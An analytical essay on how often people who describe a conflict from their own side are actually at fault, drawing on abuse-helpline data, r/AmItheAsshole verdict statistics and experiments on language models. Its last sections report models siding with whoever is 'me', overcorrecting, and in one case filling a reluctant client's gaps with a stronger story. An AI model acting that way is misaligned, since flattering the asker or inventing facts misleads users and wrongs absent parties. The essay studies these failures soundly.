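Any published "rate of danger" depends on what researchers measure and whom they count, and one possible reason for the difference is where they drew the line for controlling behavior. Johnson's clusters split a particular group of people into high and low controllers, while Graham-Kevan and colleagues counted someone as controlling only if they scored at least two standard deviations above the average in an outside sample. They also suggest that men in Mozambique may need less overt control to dominate a wife, in which case a Western questionnaire would miss some of them. Their classification ignored sexual violence, so a woman whose partner had forced her into sex but never hit her could count as being in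 a nonviolent relationship.

The women in Maputo also came by several routes. Some referred themselves, and others came through women's organisations or the police, but nobody recorded how many came by each route. Graham-Kevan and colleagues think the route matters, because a woman reaches a shelter when she has decided that something is wrong, while a case reaches court when the justice system has decided so. Couples in which both partners are violent and controlling may see less of a problem themselves, and would then turn up in court more often than in shelters.

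Like the shelter's clients, an AI assistant's users come because they themselves think something may be wrong. Most people who regard mutual violence as normal would not ask about it.

Johnson's later work defends the sampling argument. In *Intimate Terrorism and Situational Couple Violence in General Surveys*, Johnson, Leone and Xu (2014) argue that earlier researchers made a critical error by using data on current spouses to tell the types apart. In a national American survey of violence against women, they found little intimate terrorism among current spouses and had to use reports on former spouses to study it. They think the same is likely to be true of all general surveys. This suggests another filter, because people can describe a terrifying marriage to an interviewer much more easily once they are out of it, but it doesn't answer the objection about relying on one partner's word.

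Studies that recruit couples through ordinary channels find very little fear. *The prevalence of intimate partner violence among couples* recruited couples through a parenting course offered to everyone, and fewer than 1 percent reported fearing for their safety because of physical violence. The researchers warn that the violence still differed in important ways from Johnson's description of situational violence, so violence that isn't "terrorism" shouldn't be assumed to be harmless.

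Misjudging the population can also make help less useful. *The impact of a referral card-based intervention on intimate partner violence* describes a trial with pregnant women that found no significant benefit. Of about 190 women, 67 percent reported suffering violence and 63 percent reported using violence themselves. The researchers had earlier reported that 22 women in a much larger group, or 1.2 percent, said they feared the perpetrator. One explanation the researchers give for the trial's result is that the intervention did not suit the kind of violence these women experienced.

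### The Men's Advice Line

Anyone can call a helpline, whereas shelters and courts turn people away or require a reason. Helpline callers are therefore a better comparison for people who write to an assistant, although callers still have to believe they have the kind of problem that the helpline handles.

The Men's Advice Line is a British helpline for male victims of domestic abuse, run by the charity Respect. *Toolkit for Work with Male Victims of Domestic Abuse* (Martin and Panteloudakis, 2019) analyses 31,341 calls to the line from 2014 to 2019. In 17,823 of these the caller initially presented as a victim, and in 588 as a perpetrator. Most of the rest came from professionals, friends and family. By callers' own descriptions, victims outnumbered perpetrators about thirty to one, but a helpline for victims would probably get a ratio like that whatever its callers had done.

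The toolkit warns frontline workers that men who present as victims may be victims, may be in unhappy but not abusive relationships, or may be perpetrators. Mark, an example of the second group, emailed to say that his partner was abusing him verbally and emotionally. She criticised him for not getting a job and preferred her friends' company, but he described no violence, did not seem afraid of her, and often did not do what she wanted. The toolkit's earlier assumption was that perpetrators came to find out what support their partners were getting, but it now suggests that they more commonly come because they feel wronged.

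Although the data set is large, it is not clear how many callers belong to each group. Martin and Panteloudakis write that about one in ten callers who present as victims appear not to be in an abusive relationship. Elsewhere they write that in about half of such calls, the man had suffered no physical or sexual assault and did not describe fear or control. The smaller figure may cover only the clear cases, but they don't explain the difference. Staff also set out to record their own conclusions about callers, but the published findings don't include how many perpetrators presented as victims, which is the figure an assistant's developer would most want.

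Even a clear figure would depend on the staff's judgment, because they heard only from the caller. They could ask the caller questions, though, which someone reading a single message can't do.

Workers using the toolkit try to find out "who is doing what to whom" and with what consequences. In a short conversation, the worker asks the man about the last violent or frightening incident, the worst one, and what he usually does when one happens. The worker then asks whether he has ever been injured and whether his partner has, and whether he is frightened of her and thinks she is frightened of him.

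Afterwards the worker goes through a checklist of 23 statements, noting which have evidence for them. Fear of violence, injury and a feeling of being controlled suggest that the caller is a victim, while a partner who has been hurt, is afraid or lives under the caller's control suggests that the caller is a perpetrator. A separate group of statements covers violence in self-defence, to protect children or in retaliation, so that a victim who hit back does not automatically count as an abuser. If the evidence is mixed, the worker is supposed to record no conclusion and keep assessing.

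Some of the statements are weaker than others. For example, workers must judge whether a description of violence sounds "authentic", and a frightened man who tells his story badly could fail that test. The questions about injury and fear are more definite.

The toolkit reports that victims are more likely than perpetrators to acknowledge any abusive behaviour of their own, while a perpetrator whose partner has retaliated may describe that one incident at length and say little about everything else. In the theory section, an unfavourable account of oneself was treated as evidence of fault, with an illustrative likelihood ratio of 3. Among people in abusive relationships the ratio could be below 1, so that "I think I'm the abusive one" would be a reason to suspect that the speaker is not. This observation comes from practitioners' experience and no one has quantified it, but an assistant still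 shouldn't assume that self-blame is equally strong evidence of fault for everyone who expresses it.

Respect has since said that the helpline does not screen callers and that nobody has to prove he is a victim to get help. It distinguishes screening, which decides whether someone may use a service, from assessment, which identifies what kind of help the person needs. It also says that the toolkit is meant for face-to-face work and is not the helpline's model, since its full assessment would take three to four hours. This is slightly inconsistent with the toolkit, which offers its shorter list of questions for telephone calls too.

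According to Respect, staff ask callers about their own violence to understand the risk the callers face, because severe harm is more likely when both partners are violent. An admission of violence can therefore make it more likely both that a caller is at fault and that he is in danger. Graham-Kevan and colleagues similarly found that aggression in Maputo tended to be most frequent among couples in mutual violent control.

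In doubtful cases, the toolkit advises staff to give out information about protection and legal rights even if they suspect that the man is violent himself. They can't be sure of their own analysis, and he could find the same information elsewhere. A policy like that works tolerably well whether perpetrators are 5 percent of callers or 30 percent, whereas giving a firm verdict on the absent partner would not.

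### Who stays on the line

Hine and colleagues studied another set of calls, made to an unnamed UK men's helpline between August 2019 and March 2020. Of 1,402 callers, 727 agreed to let the helpline record their data, and 719 of those were men who identified themselves as victims. Two thirds reported physical abuse, 82 percent psychological abuse and 48 percent jealous or controlling behaviour.

These men sound worse off than the Men's Advice Line's callers, about half of whom described no assault, fear or control, but the two studies measured different things. In the later study, call handlers recorded the kinds of abuse that callers reported, and the published results do not separate victims, unhappy partners and perpetrators. Data are also missing for nearly half of all callers. The rate of physical abuse among all 1,402 could be anywhere from 34 percent, if none of the missing callers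 had suffered it, to 83 percent, if all of them had. Handlers skipped the questions when callers were too distressed, so the missing calls may well include some of the worst cases.

Features of the service affected who got through. Of the men who answered the question, 65 percent said they would not have called if the line had not been confidential. Half had tried before and failed to reach anyone, so the sample overrepresents people who kept trying. An AI assistant answers at once and at least appears private, so its users should include people who would give up on a busy helpline.

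People at higher risk were not reliably more likely to call, either. Only 3 percent of the callers reported a disability, although national figures put the rate of abuse at 7.5 percent for disabled men and 3.2 percent for other men. People in more danger can be less likely to ask for help if the circumstances that endanger them also make asking harder.

The largest contrast is in when people sought help. About 68 percent of the callers said the abuser was their current partner. In the review of frontline services for high-risk victims that Hine and colleagues use for comparison, only 18 percent were still in a relationship with the abuser when they arrived. Those services see mostly women, so the two groups differ in more than how they sought help. Advice to confront the abuser could endanger someone who still lives with them, and the abuser might read the conversation.

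### The clinician's illusion

The abuse had lasted an average of 6.45 years before the men called, with a median of five. Hine and colleagues suggest that men may take a long time to disclose abuse. That is plausible, but the callers would have had long histories of abuse even if they had not been slow to call.

*The Clinician's Illusion* (Green, 2014) recounts that the psychologists Patricia and Jacob Cohen noticed that clinicians tended to overestimate the severity of serious mental health problems. In 1984, the Cohens attributed part of this to sampling. Clinicians see people who are ill now, and someone who is ill for longer is more likely to be among their patients. Researchers come closer to sampling everyone who ever falls ill.

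Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people develop an illness each year, and that 80 of them recover in six months while 20 stay ill for ten years. Once the totals are stable, 40 people with the short form (80 × 0.5) and 200 with the long form (20 × 10) are ill at any moment. A clinician who sees a cross-section of these patients would find that 83 percent are long-term cases, although only 20 percent of people who get the illness have the long form.

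Duration works here like a selection ratio, multiplying the odds of a long case. Those odds are 1 to 4 among new patients, and a long case lasts 20 times as long as a short one, so the odds among current patients are 5 to 1.

The same applies to the helpline. If men were equally likely to call in any month of an abusive relationship, a ten-year relationship would produce ten times as many calls as a one-year relationship. Some of the 6.45-year average must come from this and some from real reluctance to call, but the average alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

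The length of a conflict would also affect how likely it is to appear in a sample of chat logs. Anthropic's researchers counted each user only once, which stops a person who writes every day from dominating the sample. But someone in a ten-year conflict is still far more likely to have a reason to write in any given week than someone whose quarrel ended within days. To estimate how common long conflicts are among all conflicts, a researcher would have to give longer conflicts less weight or sample conflicts as they begin.

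An assistant doesn't need that correction for its own prior, because long-running troubles are over-represented among the people writing to it today. The clinicians were also right about their own patients, but wrong to generalise to everyone who gets the illness.

### What each side leaves out

If perpetrators call a victims' helpline because they feel wronged, many of them are presumably sincere. Psychologists have compared the stories people tell about being hurt with the stories they tell about hurting someone, and the differences help explain how a violent man could sound honest when he describes himself as the victim.

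In the stories collected for *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, people who had angered someone usually presented what they did as meaningful and understandable, and left out the lasting damage. People who had been angered tended to leave out the other person's reason and call the behaviour arbitrary, gratuitous or incomprehensible. An assistant told that "he just exploded for no reason" should therefore allow for a reason, good or bad, that the writer never knew or has left out.

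These participants were describing different incidents, which might partly explain why the two sets of stories differed. Stillwell and Baumeister removed that problem by giving everyone the same story. Those who identified with the perpetrator embellished the mitigating circumstances and their own kind acts, while those in the victim's role concentrated on details that made the offence look severe. In one of the three studies, the researchers told some participants to be as accurate as possible, but participants in both roles distorted the story in all three. Asking a user to be fair to the other person takes little effort and is worth doing, but it probably won't recover the missing facts.

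A person's role in a conflict seems to shape their story more than the sort of person they are. In *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005) asked 112 children and teenagers each to tell one story about being hurt by a peer and one about hurting a peer. The victim and perpetrator stories were equally long and detailed, but the victim stories were more coherent and focused more on the teller, while the perpetrator stories moved back and forth between the two people's points of view. A listener who trusts a coherent story over a muddled one will therefore tend to favour whoever feels they were the victim.

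McCarthy, Rivers and colleagues (2022) describe the asymmetry between the two roles as well established, but few experiments have tested when it is especially strong. Not everyone who does wrong makes excuses. Simply Psychology's *Betrayers usually accept personal responsibility for their actions* reports a study in which people who had betrayed a partner overwhelmingly took responsibility and did not blame the person they had hurt. Betrayal may be a special case, because an affair is hard to see as an overreaction to a provocation. In a shouting match, both people can feel like the victim, and both may write to an assistant as the victim.

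A message in which the writer comes across as the victim is therefore better evidence of how the writer feels than of what the writer did. A man whose partner hit him once, after years of his threats, can describe that night vividly and truthfully. The toolkit's question about whether she is afraid of him can bring out the threats, which he is likely to have left out.

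## Verdicts on an online forum where people ask if they were wrong

On r/AmItheAsshole, a forum on the large discussion site Reddit, strangers give a public verdict on nearly every story. The Men's Advice Line, by contrast, never published how many of its callers were in the wrong. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025) recounts that the photographer Marc Beaulac started the forum in 2013 after a quarrel about the temperature in his office. He had to wear a suit, and when a colleague dressed for the beach complained of the cold, he told her to put on a sweater and left the air conditioning on. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) calls the forum the largest known online collection of such dilemmas. Researchers often test AI models on its posts.

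A user describes a conflict in a post whose title must begin with "AITA" ("Am I the asshole") or "WIBTA" ("Would I be the asshole"). Other users comment, and a comment that judges the post carries one of five tags:

- YTA ("you're the asshole"): the poster was wrong.
- NTA ("not the asshole"): the poster was not wrong, and the other side was.
- ESH ("everyone sucks here"): both sides were wrong.
- NAH ("no assholes here"): nobody was wrong.
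- INFO: the commenter needs to know more.

Readers vote the comments up or down. After 18 hours, a bot labels the post with the tag of the highest-scoring comment, as Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues explain in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022). The label depends on votes for a single comment, not on how many commenters took each view. YTA and ESH both count as putting the poster at fault.

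### Counting comments and counting posts

Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021), in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, collected 7,500 posts from 2017 to 2019, with 1,260,818 comments that gave a verdict. Of these, 717,006 cleared the poster, 372,850 blamed the poster, 91,903 blamed nobody and 79,059 blamed everyone. About 36 percent of the comments found the poster at least partly at fault.

The 36 percent is a share of comments, so it doesn't show how many posters were at fault. A post with 1,000 comments counts a hundred times as much as a post with ten, and posts that the crowd condemns attract more comments. Nguyen and colleagues counted an average of 107.6 under YTA posts and 79.4 under NTA posts. The share also includes blaming comments on posts where most people sided with the poster. If 70 of 100 commenters clear a poster, the other 30 still count as blaming comments.

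Suppose the crowd finds the poster wrong in 20 of every 100 posts, posts attract comments at those average rates, and a quarter of the commenters under every post (an invented figure) disagree with the verdict. Then 38 percent of all comments would blame the poster, nearly twice the 20 percent of posts in which the crowd did.

According to *amitheasshole flairs*, a web page that tabulates the labelling bot's records, 72 percent of posts labelled between November 2022 and early April 2023 were marked NTA, 16 percent YTA, 5 percent NAH and 4 percent ESH. About 20 percent of posters were therefore judged to be at fault. The page's rows add up to about 42,000 posts, but its stated total is 45,597, so the true share could be anywhere from 18 to 26 percent, depending on how the missing posts were labelled. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci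 Morales, 2024) reports a similar rate, 22 percent, in 33,421 posts from 2014 to 2020 in which the poster gave their age and gender.

One in five describes posters better than 36 percent does, but a label treats a narrow majority and a unanimous crowd alike. Yudkin and colleagues instead calculated the share of judgments under each post that went against the poster, weighting some comments more than others. The average was 31 percent, higher than the share of condemned posts because many people who are cleared still have critics.

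Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on how such divisions affect people's opinions, reported in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They took 135 posts with 54,827 verdicts, deliberately including many divisive posts, and measured how many commenters on each side sounded certain. When the minority was smaller than about 30 percent, the majority was usually more certain. Near an even split, either side could be more certain.

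They then asked 2,159 people to judge two of the dilemmas each, with or without information about the crowd, and to judge them again. Among people who saw nothing about the crowd, 5.3 percent of judgments weakened, meaning the person switched sides or lost confidence. Among those who saw only how the crowd had split, 15.9 percent did. Seeing the split also made some people more confident. Participants saw no arguments. Reddit's readers see other people's comments before they vote, so their votes are probably not independent, and a 90 percent majority there is weaker evidence than the same majority among people who judged separately.

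### Confession forums and debating forums

The same kind of reader can reach different verdicts on different forums. Botzer and colleagues trained a program to recognise whether a comment blames or clears someone, then ran it on ten other Reddit forums where commenters don't use the tags. The program was correct about 89 percent of the time on r/AmItheAsshole, but they could not verify that it worked as well on the other forums.

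Among users who had received at least 50 such judgments, about a tenth received almost 40 percent of the negative ones. Users with unusually bad records wrote a larger share of the comments on r/confessions and r/TrueOffMyChest, where people confess things, than on r/legaladvice or r/CasualConversation.

Part of the reason may well be that guilty people go where they can confess, since Reagle describes r/confessions as a place for nasty secrets, with no rules. But r/changemyview, a debating forum, also had a high concentration of these users, and commenters there blamed some of them just for refusing to change their minds. Verdicts also depend on a forum's rules about comments, not only on what the posters did. On r/offmychest, all comments must support the poster, so a person who behaved terribly could still get a kind reply.

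Some users with bad records also asked about the same situation repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. Commenters often found the earlier posts and used them against the poster. An AI assistant that can't see earlier conversations would miss the repetition.

### Why men receive more blame

In the sample that Betti and colleagues studied, the odds of being blamed were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. Given the overall rate of blame, that means about 31 percent of men and 17 percent of women were blamed. Botzer and colleagues found a smaller gap on two relationship forums, where their program classed as negative roughly a third of the verdicts on men and just over a quarter of those on women.

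The readers might be biased against men, or men might post worse stories. To separate these explanations, Betti and colleagues used a language model to pair men's posts with similar posts by women. Among 699 pairs, the odds ratio fell to 1.52. Human raters then checked 100 of the pairs and found that many were not very similar. In the similar pairs, readers blamed men 3 percentage points more often than women, with a margin of error from 10 points less often to 16 points more. In the dissimilar pairs, the gap was 30 points.

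This favours the explanation that men post stories in which they behaved worse, perhaps because they are more confident about sharing dubious conduct, while more women come for support. But the title's "not biased" is too strong, because the margin of error includes a bias of 16 points, larger than the gap between men and women in the full sample. A small bias against men also remained in stories about friendship and relationships, the ones most relevant to an assistant asked about a partner.

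Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, analysed 126,716 comments from 2018 to 2022 and found that commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender. The effect rose to 5.4 points when the poster and the other party were of different genders, and disappeared when they were of the same gender. Women wrote 81 percent of the comments, so this favouritism helps women more often than men. But a 3.18-point effect would account for only about 2 points of the roughly 14-point gap between male and female posters.

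*The Blame Game* (Xi and Singh, 2023) reports that men receive more blame than women, whether they wrote the post or were the other party in it. Men's willingness to share their own bad behaviour can't explain the blame they get in other people's posts. That blame could come from biased readers, from women posting mainly when a man has treated them badly, or from men behaving worse in these quarrels. The gap therefore can't be used to measure how men and women behave in disputes generally.

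### From a quarrel to a data set

These figures cover only quarrels that made someone doubt themselves enough to write a few hundred words about what happened. That excludes people who feel sure they were right. It also excludes many who were obviously wrong and know it, which is why Yudkin and colleagues think the worst cases of harm are probably missing.

Self-doubt is a poor guide to whether someone did wrong. About 24 percent of the posts in the study involved not doing something that another person wanted or expected, and readers condemned this conduct least. On average, 24 percent of the judgments on such posts went against the poster, compared with 45 percent for cheating. People who worry about having said no seem to worry more than they need to. Self-doubt could raise or lower the rate of fault among people who ask, but it clearly leads many conscientious people who did nothing wrong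 to ask.

To check whether Reddit users have unusual worries, the same researchers asked a representative sample of 510 Americans about a time they feared they had been in the wrong. The types of dilemma that were common on Reddit also tended to be common in the survey (a correlation of 0.73), and the types Reddit condemned most tended to get the harshest ratings in the survey (0.68). These correlations suggest that Reddit users' dilemmas are fairly typical, but they don't measure the overall rate of fault. They would be just as high if Reddit condemned every type of conduct half as often as the survey's judges did.

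People who expect approval have more reason to post, which lowers the rate of "wrong" verdicts. The forum's users have long discussed whether people come there for validation, and the forum's name may deter those who fear the answer. Invented stories may raise the rate, since Xi and Singh note that some people make up posts to provoke outrage.

Moderators then remove a great deal of content. They took 445,160 actions, such as removing posts or banning users, in the five months covered by the bot's records. Reagle lists romance, sex, health, revenge and violence among the banned topics. Removing revenge stories probably lowers the rate of fault. Removing violent stories excludes both attackers and victims, so it could raise or lower the rate. Because violence is banned, the forum's verdicts also can't be used to estimate how many people who ask for advice are in danger.

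The rate of YTA verdicts is even lower in samples that favour posts with many votes. Cannon, Crouse and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Downvote A$$$$$$s!!*, collected the forum's top 1,000 posts from one month and found eight NTA labels for every YTA label. The ratio in the bot's records was about 4.5 to 1. The two samples come from different years, which may explain part of the gap, but Botzer and colleagues also found that posts on other forums score higher when the top comment clears the poster. Readers seem to enjoy siding with someone who has been wronged.

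Researchers often set a minimum number of comments, which pushes the rate back up because condemned posts attract more comments. Xi and Singh kept only posts with at least 50 direct replies and dropped the ESH and NAH labels. In their sample, 38 percent of posters were at fault. Dropping the same two labels from the bot's records gives 18 percent. The minimum can't explain the whole difference, because Xi and Singh had other requirements and the forum changes over time. Nguyen and colleagues found that NTA's share of posts fell from 65 percent in 2018 to 55 percent in 2019, and by the time of the bot's records it was 72 percent.

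The choice of what to count matters so much that one forum has yielded rates from 11 to 38 percent:

| Source | What it counts | Share against the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Cannon and colleagues | One month's most popular posts, YTA and NTA only | 11% |
| *amitheasshole flairs* | Posts labelled over five months | 20% |
| Betti and colleagues | Posts whose authors gave their age and gender | 22% |
| Hou and colleagues | Comments by people of known age and gender | 30% |
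| Yudkin and colleagues | Average share of judgments under each post | 31% |
| Botzer and colleagues | Comments on posts with at least 50 comments | 36% |
| Xi and Singh | Posts with at least 50 direct replies, YTA and NTA only | 38% |

### Would the rate hold in a private chat?

Like an AI assistant, Reddit's readers hear only one party's account, even though the forum tells posters to present both sides. Commenters can ask questions, but the eventual top comment appears on average only 14.5 minutes after the post, which leaves little time for answers. Commenters therefore judge fault based on the poster's version of events.

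This makes the ratio of 4.5 NTA labels to each YTA label hard to interpret. If the labels are all correct, then in disputes with one party at fault, the blameless party is about 4.5 times as likely to post, a selection ratio of about 0.22. If both parties are instead equally likely to post, half of these posters are at fault, and readers would produce the same labels by clearing nearly two thirds of the at-fault posters because of how they told the story. Both explanations fit the labels equally well but imply very different priors. Posters could settle some cases by reporting what happened later, but Reagle notes that such updates are rare.

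The forum's rate would hold among people who ask an assistant only if several things were true. They would have to be asking whether they were wrong, as everyone on the forum does, but many want something else, such as help with an apology. Their quarrels would have to be similar to the forum's, but the forum sends breakups elsewhere and assistants get plenty of questions about them. Asking in private instead of in front of thousands of strangers would have to affect people's willingness to ask equally, whether or not they were at fault. People would also have to be equally frank in both places, and the assistant's developer would have to accept the standards of a young and largely American crowd.

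A developer could correct for some of these differences. For example, if an assistant gets more questions about money and fewer about weddings, the developer could weight the forum's rate for each topic by how often users raise that topic. Differences in who is willing to ask are much harder to correct for. The privacy of a chat would raise the share of people at fault above the forum's, as would the lack of an audience to attract people who want public support. The ease of asking could lower that share. The forum's data can't show which effect is larger, because they include only people who were willing to post.

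## Experiments on how language models judge one-sided accounts

A language model that answers "Was I wrong?" relies on some prior about how often people who ask this are at fault, even though nobody knows the true rate. Forum records can't isolate that prior because each asker describes a different quarrel, but experimenters can keep the quarrel fixed and change only who is speaking.

### Changing who is "me"

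Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, assembled 60 disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree, dirty dishes, a loan or custody of a child. Each dispute was described in two paragraphs based on the same facts, one from each party's point of view. The models always received both paragraphs in full. Only the order of the paragraphs and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed, which made four formats per dispute. The model had to side with one party by answering "You" or "Them".

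The researchers measured the lean in logits, the natural logarithms of odds, so each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. When a party went from "them" to "me", OpenAI's GPT-4.1 moved toward that party by 9.34 logits on average. In a dispute that GPT-4.1 would otherwise treat as a toss-up, this shift gives it a 99 percent chance of siding with whoever is "me". Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, moved by 16.10 logits. Qwen leaned toward the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned the other way in a minority of them. Both models are well behind current ones.

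Instructions had little effect on Qwen's lean toward the user, which stayed above 11 logits under all of them. GPT-4.1's lean fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits under most instructions. When told not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and leaned 5.94 logits against the user.

A more successful remedy was to show the model the answer of a copy of itself that wasn't told who was asking. The copy read the same two accounts under random labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 79 percent of the time, and the lean toward the user became much smaller but didn't disappear. The model followed the copy 83 percent of the time when the copy favored the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Christian and Mazor take this to mean that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". That is a strong reading of a seven-point difference, since a model that merely averaged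 the copy's answer with its own lean would produce the same pattern.

In ordinary use, the model usually has no paragraph from the other party. A blinded copy of the model, which isn't told who is asking, would therefore still have only one side's account.

### When siding with the asker is an error

A model that gives the same answer whichever party is "me" does not use the asker's identity as evidence. That is correct only if both parties are equally likely to ask. They were in the experiment, because the researchers made each party "me" equally often. In ordinary use, one party may be more likely to ask than the other.

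Suppose exactly one of two people, Ana and Ben, was at fault, and their accounts make either equally likely. If blameless people are 4.5 times as likely to ask as people at fault, and Ana asks, the probability that she was at fault is 1 in 5.5, or 18 percent. If Ben had asked instead, his probability would also be 18 percent. An assistant that told each of them "you were probably not the one in the wrong" would look inconsistent, but both answers would be right given who asked.

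This makes it possible to work out which selection ratio would justify a given gap. If Ana asks, her odds of being blameless are multiplied by g/f, the rate at which blameless people ask divided by the rate at which people at fault ask. If Ben asks, Ana's odds of being blameless are divided by g/f. Switching the asker therefore changes the odds by the square of g/f, and:

justified gap in logits = 2 × ln(g/f)

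| Case | Gap toward the asker | Selection that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1 | Blameless party about 3,100 times likelier to ask |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3 | Blameless party about 107 times likelier to ask |
| Forum labels taken at face value | 3.0 | Blameless party 4.5 times likelier to ask |
| Same answer to both parties | 0 | Both equally likely to ask |
| GPT-4.1 told not to be sycophantic | −5.9 | Party at fault about 19 times likelier to ask |

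The models' exact ratios shouldn't be taken literally, because the odds behind a forced one-word answer are not carefully weighed probabilities. Still, it is hard to imagine blameless people being a hundred times as likely to ask, so the default gaps are almost certainly errors. The smaller gaps may not be. A lean of 2.5 logits, the lowest that GPT-4.1 showed under the milder instructions, would be right if blameless people were 3.5 times as likely to ask. The experiment can't rule that out, because it measures how models respond to the word "me", not who asks.

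### One side of the story

Other tests give the model only one account at a time. ELEPHANT, a set of tests for social sycophancy, includes 1,591 pairs built from r/AmItheAsshole posts whose writers the subreddit's users had judged not to be in the wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes each pair as the original post and a retelling from the other party's perspective. The model sees each version separately and must say whether the narrator was wrong. Clearing both narrators counts as sycophancy.

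The two verdicts do contradict the crowd, which held that the other party was at fault. But every pair in the test includes one cleared and one blamed teller, which builds in a 50 percent prior that a teller is at fault. If only one in five people who ask is at fault, and most accounts flatter their tellers, a model that has to say yes or no will make the fewest mistakes by clearing nearly everyone whose story isn't damning, and it will then fail the test on many pairs. The test is better at showing that a model can't tell a wrongdoer's account from a victim's, which is a limitation whatever its cause.

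In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) rewrote 200 posts whose writers the crowd had blamed. They kept each account the same but put it in the third person, so that "I" became "Person A". Another model then compared the answers to the two versions. A pair scored 1 if the first-person answer put less fault on the asker, 0 if the third-person answer did, and 0.5 if they agreed. An average of 0.5 means that neither version got the more lenient answer more often.

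Three much newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, scored 0.56, which means softer first-person answers outnumbered softer third-person ones by 12 percentage points.

So the three frontier models behave almost as if the asker's identity carried no information. Whether this is right depends on the selection ratio. A score of 0.5 is slightly too hard on askers if blameless people ask more often, and too soft if people at fault do. The comparison is also somewhat imprecise, because a one-sided post is still one-sided when rewritten in the third person, and a model could guess whose account it was.

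But these models are lenient with posters. Isley and colleagues started with about 1,900 posts that the crowd had condemned and kept those where the model also blamed the poster, which left 949 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 975 for Gemini, 869 for Claude and 350 for Llama. The frontier models disagreed with the crowd on about half the posts. Changing "I" to "Person A" made almost no difference, so flattering the user can't be the main reason for their leniency.

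Language models that disagree with the crowd may simply have a different standard, as people do. In a separate experiment, 200 participants read a selection of posts where the crowd and a model agreed that the poster was wrong, and the participants disagreed in 27 percent of their judgments. A test that uses the crowd's verdict as the correct answer will count such disagreements as sycophancy.

Where the lean does exist, it may arise before preference training, the stage people usually blame. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, then on example answers, and then often on people's preferences between answers. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage. On all three benchmarks, the models' sycophancy scores after training on example answers were already at least 92 percent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the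 score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. For ELEPHANT, this score averages measures such as emotional validation and leaves out the flipped pairs, so it reflects manner more than verdicts. A developer who wanted to change a model's prior about askers might therefore have to look at the example answers as well as the preference data.

### The client's story and the court's findings

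In all of these tests, nobody knows who was really at fault. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an answer by using court records. Legal experts took 461 published cases from China and the United States and rewrote each as a list of pairs, matching what the client believed, in everyday language, with what the court found. Of the 5,532 pairs, 3,800 concerned disputed facts, and for these the experts also noted why the client's belief was incomplete.

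A language model played the client and was given only the client's version of events. The model being tested played the lawyer and could ask the client up to ten questions before writing a memo. A panel of other models then compared the memo with the court record. Human experts agreed with the panel on 95.5 percent of a sample of its decisions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, collected 84 percent of the facts but handled only 58 percent correctly, keeping, correcting or qualifying them as the court record required. It dealt properly with 54 percent of the legal issues. Its overall score for legal reasoning, 0.562, is the average of the 58 and 54 percent figures before rounding.

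A model can collect the facts in a one-sided account and still handle them badly. In one dispute about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a memo that covered 95 percent of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but it handled only 10 percent of the facts correctly. It accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first testing whether the client was entitled to the bonus, so the client's framing determined which questions seemed important.

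Models did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk than with cooperative ones. They had much less trouble with clients who argued back. The poor results with reluctant clients are worrying for people in danger, since fear and shame are common reasons for saying little. When one reluctant client gave evasive answers about an online report, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps with a stronger story than the client had told.

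The 3,800 disputed facts don't measure how often clients are wrong, because published lawsuits are a selected group and the experts then picked the ones with enough claims and findings to work with. A court's finding is also a judgment about evidence and may be wrong, but the court heard both sides, unlike the forum's crowd.

### How a verdict moves as the story arrives

A model's final verdict reflects both its prior and everything it has read. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) partly separates the two by showing the model each of 100 r/AmItheAsshole posts one piece at a time and recording, after each piece, the probability it gives to the poster being at fault. The early probabilities are the closest these experiments come to measuring the prior directly, because the first pieces are mostly background.

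The models received each story in two ways. In the passive version, the story arrived in pieces with only neutral acknowledgements between them. In the active version, a simulated poster told the same story in conversation and the model replied as an adviser. All seven models, which were open and had 3 to 70 billion parameters, gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault in the active version. The difference was largest early in the story. Larger models mostly corrected it as the damaging facts came in, while smaller ones tended to keep favoring the poster.

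Talking to the poster made models less accurate when the crowd had blamed the poster and more accurate when it had not. With equal weight on the two groups, the changes roughly cancelled for most models, and only two Qwen models got clearly worse. But equal weighting assumes that half of all askers are at fault. If one in five were, as the forum's labels suggest, the gains would count four times as much as the losses, and favoring the poster could make a model more accurate overall. If most askers were at fault, favoring the poster would make a model much less accurate.

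The simulated posters also differed in manner: some blamed themselves, some defended themselves and some just gave the facts. Their manner had no clear effect on the models' final verdicts, but it changed what the models said during the conversation. In 6 to 20 percent of their turns with self-blaming posters, models pushed back against fault that the poster had rightly admitted. With defensive posters, they showed more sympathy for the poster than for the other party. A user who never asks for a probability might therefore get the wrong impression from the conversation, even if the model's estimate would have been sound.

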